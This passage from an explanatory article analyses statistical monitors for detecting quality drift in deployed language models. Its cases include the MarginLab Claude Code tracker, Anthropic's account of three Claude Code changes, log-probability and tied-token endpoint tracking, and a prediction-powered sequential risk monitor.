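| Baseline known exactly | 1.5 points | 2.7 |
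| 2,500 (50 days) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,100 (22 days) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 500 (10 days) | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The usual 5% cut-off is 1.96, so the drop is not significant if the baseline comes from no more data than the month it is compared with. Another commenter raised this objection after inferring from the graphs that the tracker allowed for uncertainty in only one of the two pass rates. Even if the baseline were known exactly, the drop would be significant only with about 585 or more recent results.

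Repeated testing weakens the claim further. If the tracker made only the daily comparison, at a level of 5%, it would have about a two-in-three chance of reporting at least one false difference over 22 days with no real change. The weekly and monthly comparisons add more chances of a false report.

### What CUSUM would have made of the drop

A CUSUM designed to detect a fall from 58% to 54% gains only 0.16 per round of 50 tasks. The delay formula gives a detection time of about 32 daily rounds at an ARL floor of 200. Even if the fall had begun on the first day of the chart, the statistic would have reached only about 3.6 on average after 22 rounds, below the 5.3 threshold.

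As with other small changes, that threshold is stricter than an ARL of 200 requires. Lowering it to about 3 gives an actual ARL of roughly 200 days and a delay of about 16 days. A well-tuned test could have found a lasting 4-point drop within the period the chart covers, if the baseline really was 58%.

An uncertain baseline removes that possibility. Even fifty days of earlier rounds would leave two standard errors of 2 points on either side of the baseline estimate. If the evaluator therefore counts any rate down to 56% as unchanged, the information falls to 0.04 per round and the detection delay at a threshold of 5.3 rises to about 130 days.

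These calculations use binomial noise, which is probably too high if the tracker reruns the same 50 tasks each day. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the measured noise was about half the binomial value. With noise that low and a known baseline, the first-order delay would be only about 8 days. The tracker's operators could settle the question by publishing how much the daily scores vary while the product stays the same.

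More tasks would also help. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark on which SWE-Bench-Pro builds, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five runs would provide as much evidence in one day as the tracker gathers in 30, and a 4-point drop would take about a day to detect under the binomial model. The obstacle is cost. In a separate Hacker News exchange, the tracker's operator said 50 daily tasks cost $100 to $150 at API prices, though a $200 monthly subscription covered them. Thirty times as many tasks would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day at those prices. The operator agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and considered the weekly averages more sensitive.

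### The harness fault of 26–28 January

A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a harness fault had entered the product on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. The reply confirms that the product had a problem during the tracked period, but not that the tracker measured it.

The fault lasted at most three of the 22 days. To lower the 22-day average by 4 points on its own, it would have had to lower scores on those three days by about 29 points. It probably explains only part of the drop, and the rest may be chance or some other change.

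The tracker always runs the latest release of Claude Code with the newest model. That suits users, who receive the two together, but a change in the chart could come from either the model or Claude Code. Running an older release of Claude Code alongside would help to distinguish them.

The tracker later displayed a limit for each sample size, which *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives as ±13.8 points for 50 results, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. If the first limit is right and all results are independent, the other two should be about ±5.2 and ±2.6. The published limits are slightly tighter, so they would give more false alarms unless the longer averages are less noisy than the binomial model predicts.

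Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots the daily results of two coding agents, with a 90% confidence interval for each day. It has no alarm rule, which leaves readers to judge which changes are real. If neither agent had changed, about nine or ten of the 95 intervals for each would have missed the true rate.

### Three changes that evaluations missed or underrated

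In April 2026, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how evaluation failed in a different way for each change.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. Its evaluations showed a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, which it accepted in return for faster answers. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A better monitor would not have helped, because the company and its users disagreed about how large a loss matters.

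The second change, on 26 March, was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program discard it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic missed the bug in code reviews, automated tests and its staff's own use of the product. It needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

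A probe set would miss this bug if the harness runs each task without a break, because the affected condition would never arise. Each round would then provide no information about the bug, so adding more such tasks or lowering the threshold would not help. To catch it, an evaluator would have to include tasks with an hour's pause in the middle.

The third change was a new instruction in the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before a user's request. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the instruction went live on 16 April. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

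Anthropic doesn't state the noise in that evaluation or how many others it ran, and one drop among many results could be due to chance. Chance is less likely because the same drop appeared in two models. If the reported drop means three percentage points, a tracker with 50 tasks a day and a baseline of 58% would need about 58 days to detect it at a threshold of 5.3, but the instruction was live for only four days.

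Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. When every prompt change is evaluated, the evaluator already knows the change point and can compare the two versions, for example with a sequential probability ratio test, instead of searching for an unknown change point.

### Watching probabilities instead of answers

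A cheaper kind of monitor ignores whether answers are correct. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over several requests. For n tokens with average log-probabilities a_i in one period and b_i in another, the test statistic is

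S = Σ |a_i − b_i| / n.

The method tests whether S is unusually large by shuffling the responses between the two periods many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured accuracy as the probability that an altered model gets a higher test value than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probabilities scored 0.915, and a benchmark of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the clearer difference is in cost. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

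The method was also more sensitive to small changes. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024. With the algebra questions, a change was detectable only after about one weight in 16 had been removed. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters a model much less per step.

The team then polled 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. The alarm compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24 and went off when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The researchers chose this rule to avoid false positives because they had no record of real changes. They mention CUSUM only as a possible improvement.

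The rule has no calculated ARL. Successive values of S share most of their responses, so they are strongly correlated, and 12 standard deviations can't be converted into a false-alarm rate with a normal distribution. But the results put a rough limit on that rate. The alarm flagged 37 suspected changes in 42.8 years of combined observation. Even if all were false, that would be one false alarm per endpoint about every 14 months, or 10,000 hourly rounds.

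The number of changes the rule missed is unknown. Any rolling baseline is weak at detecting a change that takes effect gradually over weeks, because such a change would barely alter the difference between one day and the next. Providers did little to help check the alarms. Two of those contacted didn't reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

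### Any change, or a change in ability?

The letter "x" doesn't test any ability, so a shift in its log-probabilities doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. The shift can come from new weights, a different graphics processor or an altered system prompt. One of the 37 alarms came from an endpoint where the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

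For a model that keeps learning, the method is almost too sensitive. If it can detect one step of fine-tuning, it may raise an alarm after every update, even though the evaluator already knows about the updates. It is better suited to the parts of the measurement that should stay fixed, such as the judge or a frozen reference model. If the provider returns log-probabilities, an evaluator could use the method to check that the provider hasn't replaced either one. An alarm would be a reason to regrade stored answers.

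Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore use only the output tokens. They search for short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable reply. At temperature zero, repeated requests then sometimes return one token and sometimes the other. Even a slight change in the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing.

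The researchers monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days, sending up to five such prompts three times a day. They counted a change only when the replies had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least another four, so the rule takes at least four days to detect a change. It found eight changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Because that change was large, the confirmation provides little evidence of how accurately the method detects small ones.

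### A sequential test on a question-answering model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a monitor for cases in which correct answers are expensive to obtain. The monitor has a proven limit on false alarms. At each step, the deployed model answers one question with a known answer and 15 questions without known answers. A second model answers the same questions, and the monitor provisionally counts each disagreement as an error.

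The labelled question corrects for the second model's own mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate for a step is

share of disagreements on the 15 questions + (true error − provisional error on the labelled question).

Suppose the models disagree on six of the 15 questions and also on the labelled one, which the deployed model answered correctly. The estimate is then 0.40 + (0 − 1) = −0.60. A real error rate can't be negative, but these estimates average out to the true rate over many steps, however poor the second model is. A better second model makes the estimates less noisy.

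The monitor keeps a running average of the estimates from the first step onwards. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on this average exceeds the upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance. The confidence limits hold simultaneously at all times, so the evaluator can check after every step.

In the experiment, a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from existing benchmarks. From step 200 on, Zhang and colleagues gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The true running average passed the tolerated level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm around step 500 on average, compared with step 530 for a version that used only the labelled questions. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450. Among runs without a harmful shift, the share with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step.

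The alarm therefore came 300 steps after the shift and 220 steps after the average had become unacceptable. Part of the delay arose because the monitor, like Schirmer and colleagues', averages over the whole history, so the 200 good early steps held back the alarm. The 15 unlabelled questions per step shortened the delay by only about 30 steps, which is worthwhile if they require almost no resources.

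This experiment changed only the questions, not the model, but the test could monitor changes in either. It could also be used to detect gains if the evaluator counted correct answers instead of errors, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only on deterioration.

### Comparing the evidence

The cases differ in what they can show about a sequential test:

| Case | Measurement | Sequential test with a known error rate? | True change point known? | Direction |
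|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Internal evaluations and user reports | None described | Yes, afterwards | Losses |
| MarginLab | Pass rate on 50 tasks a day | No, repeated 95% comparisons | Only for the harness fault | Losses |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Internal evaluations and user reports | None described | Yes, afterwards | Losses |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities at 189 endpoints | No, a 12-standard-deviation rule | No | Any change |
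| Tied tokens | Short replies from 53 endpoints | No, a four-day rule | For one of eight alarms | Any change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Error rate on a stream of questions | Yes | Yes, the researchers set it | Losses |

The monitors that ran on real services had no calibrated false-alarm rate. The one monitor with a proven limit on false alarms ran on a stream that its researchers had assembled, as did Li's experiments with changing judges. Anthropic's two accounts describe well-dated changes but include no series of scores on which to test a CUSUM afterwards.

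None of these monitors was meant to detect an increase in ability, and none of the tests tracked a language model's ability through continual training. Cursor's regression checks on each new version of Composer come closest in practice. The simulated group of agents kept learning, but its chart didn't measure ability.
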